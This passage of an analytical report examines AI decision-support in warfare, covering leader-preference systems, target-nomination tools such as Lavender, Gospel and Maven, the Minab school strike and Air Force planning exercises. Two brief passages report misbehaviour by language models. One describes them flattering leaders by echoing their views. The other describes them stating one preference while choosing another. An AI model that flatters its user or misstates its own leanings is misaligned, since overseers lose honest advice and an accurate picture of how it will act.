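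Kitware, one of the companies that build the software, later divided the task between a language model and a separate arithmetic rule. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the model sees a few examples and then only rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute. The rule then picks the option closest to the target person's values. Suppose a medic's measured value for moral desert is 0.9, and the model rates treating the thief first at 0.1 and treating the other person first at 0.8. The rule picks treating the other person first. To adapt the software to a different medic, an engineer only has to replace the 0.9. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the research paper on this design, defines the correct answer as the option whose labelled values are closest to the target, so accuracy in the paper means fidelity to the target person's values.

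The results with service personnel come from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, an undated set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues. The 64 participants were military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They first answered questions that measured four attributes, such as how far they favoured patients from their own unit. They then saw decisions by AI systems set to match them closely, set to match them badly or left at a baseline, and rated their trust in each system.

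Trust rose with alignment, but the correlation was only 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together. Alignment therefore accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. Participants showed a clearer preference when they had to delegate to one of two systems, picking the aligned one over the baseline 85 per cent of the time. McVay and colleagues report no measure of whether the aligned system's decisions were better for the patients.

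DARPA (2023) gave the evaluation to CACI, a contractor that did not build the software. But two Kitware researchers co-wrote the slides, so the evaluation was not fully independent.

Kitware dates the second phase from April 2025 and places it in cybersecurity, although DARPA had originally planned mass-casualty triage. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives the goal as raising the preference for aligned systems over baseline ones from 60 to 85 per cent, but its *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) gives it as raising the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI by the same amount. The second goal is much harder to reach, because a medic can prefer one of two systems and still want to make the decision herself.

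DARPA is still funding related work. In April 2026, CoVar, a small defence contractor, announced a contract for a plug-in to align AI with the personalities of "critical decision makers" (CoVar, 2026). The announcement is the company's own description of a product it has not yet developed.

### Plans that follow a commander, and copies of one

COA-GPT, from the US Army's research laboratory, incorporates a commander's preferences during planning. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from military doctrine, a mission, a terrain description and a list of units. The model wrote courses of action for an attack across a river, and the researchers ran them in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. In principle, a commander can read a plan, type a correction and get a new plan within seconds.

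Goecks and Waytowich gave COA-GPT the same two corrections every time so that they could compare versions fairly. One correction was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The other was to send the scout unit alone to one bridge and split most of the remaining force between the enemy's two artillery units. For each version, they generated five plans and simulated each one ten times. The average score rose after each correction, and the best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's score. However, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the expert or the other AI methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave each unit one order at the start, while the others could adjust throughout the battle.

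The paper concludes that the plans followed the commander's intent, but the test showed only that the model could carry out two specific orders. Both orders were good, so the higher scores do not distinguish obeying the commander from planning well. Testing a bad order as well would have been more informative. The scoring also built in preferences. It deducted ten points for each friendly unit lost, added ten for each enemy unit destroyed, and did not count civilians.

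Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes a "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University. A team under the engineer Jia Chenxing designed it to mirror a human commander's experience, ways of thinking, personality and even flaws. It has supreme command in large computer war games but does not operate outside the laboratory. According to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander*, the team wanted a stand-in because too few human commanders were available for simulations.

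The default character, which users can adjust, is a calm, experienced strategist who recalls similar situations. EurAsian Times names the aggressive Peng Dehuai, who fought American forces in Korea, and the more cautious Lin Biao as contrasting models for the character. The researchers also capped the system's memory to imitate human limits, so it discards some knowledge when full.

Flaws are useful in a war game meant to show how a real headquarters might behave, but they would make an adviser worse. The likeness is also hard to check, because Peng and Lin both died in the 1970s and nobody can ask them how they would have responded to a drone swarm.

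Chinese military writing does not support using such a copy in real command. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted articles in the armed forces' official newspaper stating that human commanders keep final authority over AI, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The counts show the institution's public position, but not what officers privately think or what the leadership will eventually do.

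### Answers decided in advance

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made a more radical proposal in their 2019 essay "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'". They argued that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little warning time before a nuclear attack, so the United States might need an AI-based system that detects an attack and directs the response according to decisions made beforehand. The title refers to a Soviet system intended to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the leadership.

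A president who decides in advance to retaliate intends to do so only if an attack is real. The record of that decision does not help the system tell a real attack from a false alarm, and the system would have to both make that judgement and apply the president's decision within minutes.

In Britain, the leader's preferences are set down on paper. Each new prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, for use if an attack destroys the government. A letter may be years old when it is opened, but the person who opens it first has to conclude that the government is gone.

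No armed force is publicly known to have fielded a system that authorises strikes based on a leader's recorded preferences. The known work consists of triage research, a planner tested in a video game, a war-game simulation and written proposals. A secret system could exist, but there is no public evidence of how one would perform.

### The system beside the official

Officials also predict what leaders want, but nobody seems to have measured how accurately ministers or top generals do this in decisions about force. The nearest evidence is medical. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies and found that relatives and other representatives predicted patients' treatment wishes correctly 68 per cent of the time. A professional adviser might do better, but knowing somebody well clearly doesn't guarantee accuracy. Testers can put hundreds of questions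 to a system before anyone relies on it, whereas few presidents would test a defence secretary this way. An official, however, can telephone the president to ask, and can hear any hesitation in the answer.

Leaders often say things for effect. In August 2012 Barack Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would be a "red line" that would change his calculations. A year later, after a large chemical attack near Damascus, he announced that he favoured a strike but asked Congress to vote first, then accepted a Russian-backed plan to remove the weapons. A system trained on the 2012 remark would probably have recommended an immediate attack. An official who had been in the room might have known whether Obama meant it as a threat, a promise or an improvised answer to a reporter. Private answers to hypothetical questions avoid some of this ambiguity because there is no enemy to deter.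 McVay and colleagues report that the medics' measured attributes predicted what they later did in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including whom they treated first, which mildly supports asking people directly, at least about triage.

Language models have a similar gap between their stated preferences and their choices. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but favoured the algorithm when they had to choose one to make the next prediction, although both had performed equally well. The lean towards the algorithm was statistically significant in 35 of 48 combinations of model and task, and a lean towards the human expert was significant in three. An officer who wants to know how a system will treat his staff's advice should therefore observe its choices,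 because its own description may mislead him.

Answers also become outdated, sometimes within days. A system that had recorded Kennedy's leaning towards an air strike on the first day of the Cuban missile crisis would have been wrong by the weekend, while the advisers who had argued with him all week knew that he had moved to a blockade. Staff can rewrite an instruction as soon as they hear of a change. Updating a model fitted to paired choices takes more of the leader's time, which is scarce in a crisis, and updating a fine-tuned model requires new decisions to train it on.

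An official may tell a leader what he hopes to hear in order to keep his job. Language models can also flatter a leader, because developers commonly tune them on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A leader-preference system adds to this problem because it is designed to produce the answer the leader would give. A leader who treats that answer as a second opinion is mistaking a prediction of his own view for independent advice.

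The record may also contain flattery. Lim argues that Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers give the survivors a reason to send only good news upwards, and that AI decision-support systems which learn from their reports would reproduce the distortion. He considers systems that rely mainly on sensors much less exposed. Lim infers this effect and has not observed it in any system, though Chinese military regulations issued at the end of 2025 warn against fabricated training results. If a leader had based his past decisions on such reports, a system fine-tuned on those decisions would learn what he decides when everyone tells him that the war is going well.

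An official can recognise that a strike with 20 expected deaths is unlike anything the leader has discussed, and ask the leader about it, whereas a fitted formula returns a score for any numbers entered. Designers could make the software refer to a superior every case outside the range of the original questions, which in the worked example means every strike with more than five expected deaths. That safeguard is easy to add and would have caught the error. It wouldn't catch a strike with three expected deaths during secret peace talks, because neither of its two numbers is unusual. An official who knew about the talks would probably stop to ask.

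### Agreement and good decisions

DARPA argues for measuring how closely a system matches a leader on the grounds that there is no right answer to measure against. That is reasonable when two patients need treatment equally and medics disagree about whom to treat first. But a strike decision always involves questions of fact as well, such as whether the tanks at the edge of the town hold fuel, and agreeing with the leader does not make a system's answer to those correct. The division between facts and values that DeWees and colleagues propose would help, because testers could check the system's facts against the world and compare its values with the leader's.

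Agreement with a leader can be the wrong standard even for values. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which the wounded are treated. The attributes that McVay and colleagues measured included favouring patients from one's own unit and favouring those who were less to blame. If a medic would treat a lightly wounded friend before a badly wounded enemy, a system that faithfully copied the medic would break the rule every time it faced that choice, and would earn a high alignment score for doing so. Copying a leader who accepts civilian deaths out of proportion to the military gain would present the same problem.

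A test of agreement with a leader can rank a system above an adviser who is right more often, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the leader makes the right yes-or-no decision 70 per cent of the time. The system agrees with the leader in 90 per cent of cases, and its disagreements are unrelated to the leader's mistakes. It is right when it agrees with a correct decision or disagrees with a wrong one, which happens in $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$, or 66 per cent, of cases. The adviser agrees with the leader in only 80 per cent of cases but disagrees only when the leader is wrong, and so is right in 90 per cent of cases.

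A real adviser's disagreements never fall only on the leader's bad decisions. If they all fell on the good ones, the adviser would be right only half the time. The agreement rate would still be 80 per cent, so somebody has to check how the decisions turned out. That check is often impossible for decisions to go to war, so the temptation to judge advisers by agreement will be strongest there.

A leader's stated values can also be grounds for an objection. *An Ethically Assisted Future*, a student paper by Robinson at the US Naval War College, proposes an "ethical assistant" that would compare a course of action with the values a government professes and flag inconsistencies before the operation began. It could warn the leader with the limit of ten that a strike would probably kill 20. The assistant would depend on an honest statement of values and a sound forecast of deaths, and officers might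 learn to click past its warnings. Still, the staff time lost to a mistaken warning is a smaller harm than the deaths a mistaken authorisation can cause.

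## Systems that pick targets from operational data

An AI decision-support system that learns from operational data works on questions that have a correct answer, unlike a leader-preference system. For example, a site either is a fuel depot or isn't, though the attacker may never find out which.

### From raw data to a target nomination

First, drones, satellites and listening posts collect pictures, radar returns and intercepted calls. When the possible target is a person, the data is mostly records, such as who calls whom and where a phone is overnight.

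People then label part of this material with the right answers. For vehicles, they draw boxes around thousands of trucks and tanks in pictures. A photograph can't show whether someone belongs to an armed group, so the labels for people usually come from existing intelligence. Those on a list of known fighters become the positive examples, and a sample of everyone else stands for civilians. Any mistakes in the list carry over into the training, as does its definition of a fighter. Whether that definition covers a policeman or a payroll clerk is a legal question, which the person entering the labels may decide without noticing.

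Training then fits the model's weights to these labels. A simple model for people adds up points and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n))}$$

Each $x$ is 1 if the person has a certain trait and 0 if not, each $w$ is that trait's weight, and $b$ is a starting value. Suppose $b$ is −5, and the weights are 3 for telephoning a known fighter, 1.5 for changing phones often and 2 for changing address often. Someone with the first two traits has a total of −0.5 and a score of 0.38. If he also changes address often, the total rises to 1.5 and the score to 0.82. Real systems use many more traits and more complicated formulas.

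Like an image classifier's score, this one is not a probability. One reason is that engineers often train on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, because a model learns little from a handful of positive examples. If only 3 per cent of the real population are fighters, the odds implied by the score must be multiplied by 0.03/0.97. A score of 0.9, or odds of nine to one in the training set, then means about a 22 per cent chance that the person is a fighter.

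The software puts everyone whose score is above a threshold into a queue, usually with the highest scores at the top. An analyst opens each case and either rejects it or turns it into a target nomination, which then goes through vetting, validation and legal review. The analyst adds more when she can see information beyond the call records that produced the score, because those records alone give her little basis for disagreeing with it.

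### Precision, and who sets the threshold

Precision is the share of nominations that are right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

Here $TP$ and $FP$ count lawful targets and false positives among nominations, not among attacks as before. Precision is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, which is the share of all civilians whom the software wrongly marks. A vendor could truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 1 per cent for a system that is wrong about a quarter of the people it nominates.

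In a hypothetical region of one million people, 3 per cent, or 30,000, are fighters. The software correctly nominates 90 per cent of them, or 27,000, but also nominates 1 per cent of the 970,000 civilians, or 9,700. Its precision, the share of nominations that are correct, is 27,000 out of 36,700, or 74 per cent. If the false-positive rate were 0.3 per cent instead of 1 per cent, there would be 2,910 wrong nominations and precision would be 90 per cent.

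Reaching 0.3 per cent without missing more fighters takes better software or data, because raising the threshold on the same software might cut detection from 90 to 70 per cent.

| Setting | Fighters nominated | Civilians nominated | Fighters missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 27,000 | 9,700 | 3,000 | 74% |
| High threshold, same software | 21,000 | 2,910 | 9,000 | 88% |
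| Better software | 27,000 | 2,910 | 3,000 | 90% |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one adds 6,000 fighters and 6,790 civilians to the list, so most of the added names are wrong, although the list as a whole still looks fairly accurate. A commander who wants more targets should ask about the precision of the added names.

Engineers can work out both rows for the same software, but they can't say which is better, because that depends on how bad it is to nominate a civilian compared with missing a fighter. Let $B$ be the benefit of a correct nomination, $C$ the harm of a wrong one and $p$ the real chance that a person is a fighter. Nominating is worthwhile when $pB > (1-p)C$, which is the same as $p > C/(B+C)$. If a wrong nomination is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold should be 0.9. If they count equally, it should be 0.5. This ratio can't be worked out from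 the sensor data. The rule that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt suggests a high ratio but gives no number. If no commander chooses one, the software will use whatever threshold a programmer happened to leave in it.

The threshold also needs revisiting as the war changes. In a neighbouring region where only 0.5 per cent of people are fighters, the low threshold would produce 4,500 correct and 9,950 wrong nominations, a precision of 31 per cent, even though the software would be just as good at telling fighters from non-fighters.

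### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known reports concern Lavender, which Israel's army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, relying on six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said that the number changed depending on how broadly users defined a Hamas operative, and that a broad definition filled the list with police and civil-defence workers. Another source said that the training data had counted civil-defence workers as operatives.

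According to Abraham's sources, the army approved wide use of the lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct. If that figure is the share of listed people who were correctly identified, and it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly listed. The staff presumably compared the names with other intelligence, so "correct" would mean that two sources agreed. Some officers said that after the approval they spent about 20 seconds on each name.

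The army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently check each target against the law and the army's own rules. The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests, because a database that combines sources can also produce a ranking. They conflict over how officers used the output, and outsiders would need the system's logs to settle that.

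The army has confirmed more about Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In November 2023 it said that the system uses automatic tools to produce targets quickly, and that the aim is for its recommendations to match a human analyst's identification completely. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said earlier that year that Israel had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the May 2021 war its new targeting system produced 100 a day. These are the army's own figures for the number of targets produced. Neither the army nor its critics have published test results for Gospel's precision.

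### Maven

The American counterpart, Project Maven, began as a way to look through drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to trace the project from its first use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Google left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took its place. Maven combined object-detection models, which contractors had trained on large amounts of drone footage, with a single screen that brings different feeds together. That screen is now the Maven Smart System.

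In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. One survivor said that he and two friends, who both died, were driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but a picture of a vehicle at night could hardly have shown whether the men inside were fighters.

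The number of strikes Maven has aided remains secret. Shabibi finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm in Somalia and reports that harm increased after Maven arrived. That comparison can't isolate Maven's effect, because the United States had loosened its rules for strikes there earlier in 2017.

The modern system covers far more than video. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that it fuses more than 150 kinds of data and sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. Staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that work that once took hours or days now takes minutes. It has a real problem to solve. General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often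 left information unused because they had too few analysts to process it.

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. An agent is software, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task of several steps and calls on other programs without a person prompting each step. It might detect a launcher in a video feed, look up the site's record, check which aircraft are near and draft an attack. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reported the intended speed and continuing concerns about how anyone would govern such agents. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a statement carried by NDTV that the network would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. His statement describes an intention, and no independent test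 of the tools is public. If nobody checks an agent's work until the plan is finished, a mistake in the first step can carry through to the plan, where it is harder to spot.

### The scale of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, Stanley said the American military had used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes. The press reported more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Los Angeles Times) and 13,000 after a month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

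None of these numbers is broken down by what the AI did for each target. A strike counts as AI-assisted whether software found the site or only matched an aircraft to a site that analysts had chosen years before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model embedded in Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. "Suggested" may mean only that Claude sorted or summarised existing records.

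The declaration also does not give the number of the 2,000 targets that had been correctly identified. Even at 99 per cent precision, 20 of them would be mistakes, as would 130 of 13,000. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that forces mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

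### What the data leaves out

When a site's use changes, its record stays the same until someone updates it. If one site in fifty changed its use each year, about 18 per cent of the records ($1 - 0.98^{10}$) would be wrong after ten years without an update. Software treats a ten-year-old label the same as one from yesterday unless someone stores the date the site was last actually checked and programs an age limit for flagging old entries.

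Context is often missing because no sensor collects it. A doctor who treats fighters may have the same pattern of calls and visits as a courier who works for them. The two differ in why they visit, which a neighbour would know but phone records do not show.

Some of the information the system lacks is held on other government networks. Secrecy compartments shut out software as well as people, and a program that can't read a file gives no sign that the file exists. Connecting the networks would help prevent mistakes caused by these gaps, but it would also let a single spy or intruder reach far more information.

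Enemies try to deceive both people and machines. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told *The Washington Post* that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Software can also fail to notice things that no human guard would miss. In *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes a DARPA test in which engineers trained a detector on marines walking about, then challenged eight marines to reach it unseen. All eight succeeded, some by somersaulting towards it, others by hiding under a cardboard box and one by dressing up as a fir tree.

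The tree costume worked because the training data contained nothing like it, and ordinary changes in the weather or in people's habits can have the same effect. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, and about 30 per cent in snow. Current models may well do better, but confirming that would require testing them in the conditions of the next war.

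War changes how civilians behave. Abraham cites a book by the commander of Israel's signals-intelligence unit that gives frequent changes of phone and address as examples of useful signs of a militant. These signs might be useful in peacetime, but once bombing had driven most of Gaza's population from their homes, civilians were also moving repeatedly and borrowing whatever phones still worked. In the simple scoring model above, becoming a refugee and borrowing a phone would alone raise the score of a civilian with one fighter among his contacts from 0.12 to 0.82.

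### The school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran campaign, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports two missiles, while Just Security reports three strikes. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base.

The death tolls conflict. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Amnesty International's count of 156 dead, including 120 children, and Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 teachers. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a United Nations mission's count of 157 deaths. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting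 push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives a total of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. The figure 168 appears both as a count of children and as a count of everyone killed, so somebody has probably confused the two.

The Pentagon has not released its inquiry report. In October 2026, officials planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The account below therefore relies largely on unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

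The accounts agree about the target data. The building had once belonged to the base. A wall went up between 2013 and 2016, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The military's main target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to that database. According to the *New York Times*, one reason for the neglect was that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on missiles and on other countries. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds a *New York Times* finding that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, unless the building was visible but staff could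 not tell, or did not ask, what it was.

The accounts differ over warnings about outdated intelligence. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites CNN's sources, who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts to re-verify old records and that commanders set them aside to save time. Analysts had been updating mobile and more dangerous targets first. Officials interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in one program and the staff were relying on another. The remedies differ, though, because better software would not have helped commanders who were overriding warnings they already had.

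Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They also said that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms.

Nothing published indicates that an AI model classified an image of the school as a naval facility. People had attached that label years earlier. The site went into Maven with other candidates and, according to officials in the Los Angeles Times article, came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. This is the most direct link to AI on record, but it is weak, because Central Command had already put the Guard's naval division high on its list and almost any ranking method, including a spreadsheet, might have moved the site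 up. Sources told Semafor in March that people, not AI, were to blame, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that a system decided on the attack by itself.

Maven seems more likely to have contributed less directly. Officials said it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. People had spent some of those hours looking at sites. The software made it feasible to meet a political demand for an overwhelming first day, but it did not create that demand. It also did not cause the cut in the Central Command team that checks for civilian harm, which went from ten people to one. No one on that team reviewed the school, and it is unclear whether a review would have caught the error.

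### Checking targets against a public map

Unlike critics of AI, several targeting experts hope that more connected systems and more automation would prevent such mistakes, for instance by automatically checking each target against public sites such as Google Maps, NDTV reports. The program would take the coordinates in a target folder, search for schools, clinics and mosques within a set distance, and send any match to a person. This check doesn't need AI, although a language model could extend it to local websites and social media.

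This check would probably have caught the error at Minab. The school had its own website, and Semafor notes that a fair amount of public information placed a school at the base. A public map is also independent of the military's records, whereas at Belgrade in 1999 reviewers compared a wrong location with databases that contained the same error.

An alert only helps if somebody acts on it, and CNN's sources describe commanders who did not. In a crowded city nearly every target has a school or clinic nearby. If the check flagged 30 per cent of 13,000 targets, staff would have 3,900 alerts to clear, most of them about buildings the planners already knew of. The check would probably work better if it kept a flagged site off the target list until a named officer had looked at a recent picture and recorded what the building was. Public maps have errors and gaps too, and an enemy who knew about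 the check could add false schools to them. Sending coordinates to a commercial website would also reveal the target list, so the military would need to maintain its own up-to-date copy of the map on a secret network.

After the strike, Palantir added similar functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told reporters that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many they had caught or missed.

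## AI and human staffs compared in planning exercises

Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the Iran campaign. The best public evidence comparing AI decision-support systems with human staffs therefore comes from exercises, where both can work on the same invented problem. Most of these exercises test how well each plans an operation and stop before anyone has to authorise a strike.

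### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether its officers or a program would write better plans for attacking a fuel depot, an army needs to give both the same deadline and the same information in an equally usable form. If the officers get a stack of documents and the program gets the same facts in a clean table that an engineer spent days preparing, the engineer deserves part of the credit for the program's plan, and those days should count towards the program's time.

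The judges should not know who wrote which plan, because an officer who distrusts AI, or whose promotion depends on it, may let that affect the marks. Somebody would first have to put all the plans into one format, since a program's prose and layout are often easy to recognise. The judges should also agree on what counts as a workable plan before they read any, or they can later dismiss the mistakes in a plan they favour as minor.

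The army should compare a typical program with a typical staff, or the best with the best. If the same officers plan twice, once without the program and once with it, half of them should use the program first, because people improve with practice. The army also has to decide whether it is testing the program alone or officers who use it. A program could write better plans than a staff and still make that staff's plans worse, for instance if checking its output took time the officers needed to think about the enemy.

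No published test of AI against a human staff seems to meet all these conditions.

### DASH-1: "on par" with human error

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. They focused on the work of air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them tasks during a fight. In each experiment, software developers spent about two weeks building tools for one small part of that job, and military crews then tried the tools in simulated combat.

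Four companies and an Air Force coding team took part in DASH-1, with American and Canadian crews. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official press release, describes the task as working out which actions towards a given object or unit were possible, permissible and desirable. The answer might be a strike, a rescue or a resupply flight. The crews first ran a scenario with their usual tools, then ran similar but not identical scenarios with the new software.

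Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project, said average decision time fell seven-fold with the software. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. He called its errors "on par with human error, not bad for a week's worth of coding". Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that, in the Air Force's view, the number of decisions increased without a loss of quality.

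Cannon gave no error rate for either side, and it matters whether he meant the rate or the number of errors. Suppose a crew working alone produces 30 solutions, three of them wrong. Software with the same error rate and three times the output would produce 90 solutions, nine of them wrong, so somebody would have six more mistakes to catch.

The crews always used the software second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. But practice on one scenario is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, so most of the gain in speed probably came from the software.

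### DASH-2: a general and a press release

DASH-2, held in the summer of 2025, had the narrower task of choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Developers from six companies and the Air Force watched crews work without help and designed tools for them. The final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools.

Henley's favourable press release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds, offered 30 times more options than human-only teams and was as accurate as they were. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

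Days later, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, a member of the team behind the experiment, gave reporters a more cautious account. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports him saying that the human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. But he said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* includes his example that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Nothing in such a plan looks odd, so an officer has to know both the weapon and the forecast to catch the mistake. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

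The general's account and the press release can both be accurate if the crews' own plans were also often unworkable, and the DASH-3 results suggest that they may have been. The figure of more than 90 per cent deserves less weight, because that tool scored 70 per cent and the higher figure comes from correcting one recurring mistake after the event. A fair comparison would either use the 70 per cent or let the crews correct one recurring mistake of their own.

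Even estimates of the gain in speed differ. Claude's figures work out at 400 times as many plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who had succeeded Cannon, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster, Collins (2026) reported in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*. The two officers were presumably timing different things, perhaps the calculation alone in one case and the whole process, including the crew, in the other.

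The 6,000 solutions come to 300 for each problem. The tools ranked their options, so a crew would look at the top few rather than review an hour's full output, which would take one officer nearly 17 hours at ten seconds per solution. A commander needs to know how often the top-ranked option works, and neither Henley nor Ohlund gave that figure.

### DASH-3: 97 per cent against 48

DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with seven development teams and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems included planning an air strike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. According to Ohlund's figures, which Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software generated courses of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about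 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met the same standard.

Ohlund himself gave most of the caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also normally used classified networks with real performance data, but in the experiment they worked with unclassified approximations.

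The human crews and the software tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it. However, the company behind the winning tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. The crews had no such help, and the software's time of under a minute does not include this preparation.

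The 97 per cent is also the top result among several tools, and picking the top result tends to overstate a tool's ability. Suppose seven tools each produce a workable plan 80 per cent of the time, and judges mark 30 plans from each. By chance, the top tool will score about 89 per cent on average, nine points above its true rate, and the bottom one about 70. The usual remedy is to pick the best tool on one set of problems and then score it again on a fresh set.

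Luck of this kind can't explain the whole gap. If all seven tools had been as good as the human crews, at 48 per cent, the best of them would have scored only about 60 per cent on 30 plans. The winning tool was therefore almost certainly better than those crews at those problems. Ohlund gave only the best result, so it isn't clear whether a commander who bought one of the other tools could expect anything similar. He also said that none of the seven was ready for operational use.

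The result doesn't show that the developers had fixed the problem with clouds either. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff added it by hand, as closed airfields or delays. A tool that ignored clouds when choosing an infrared weapon might not have been marked down for it.

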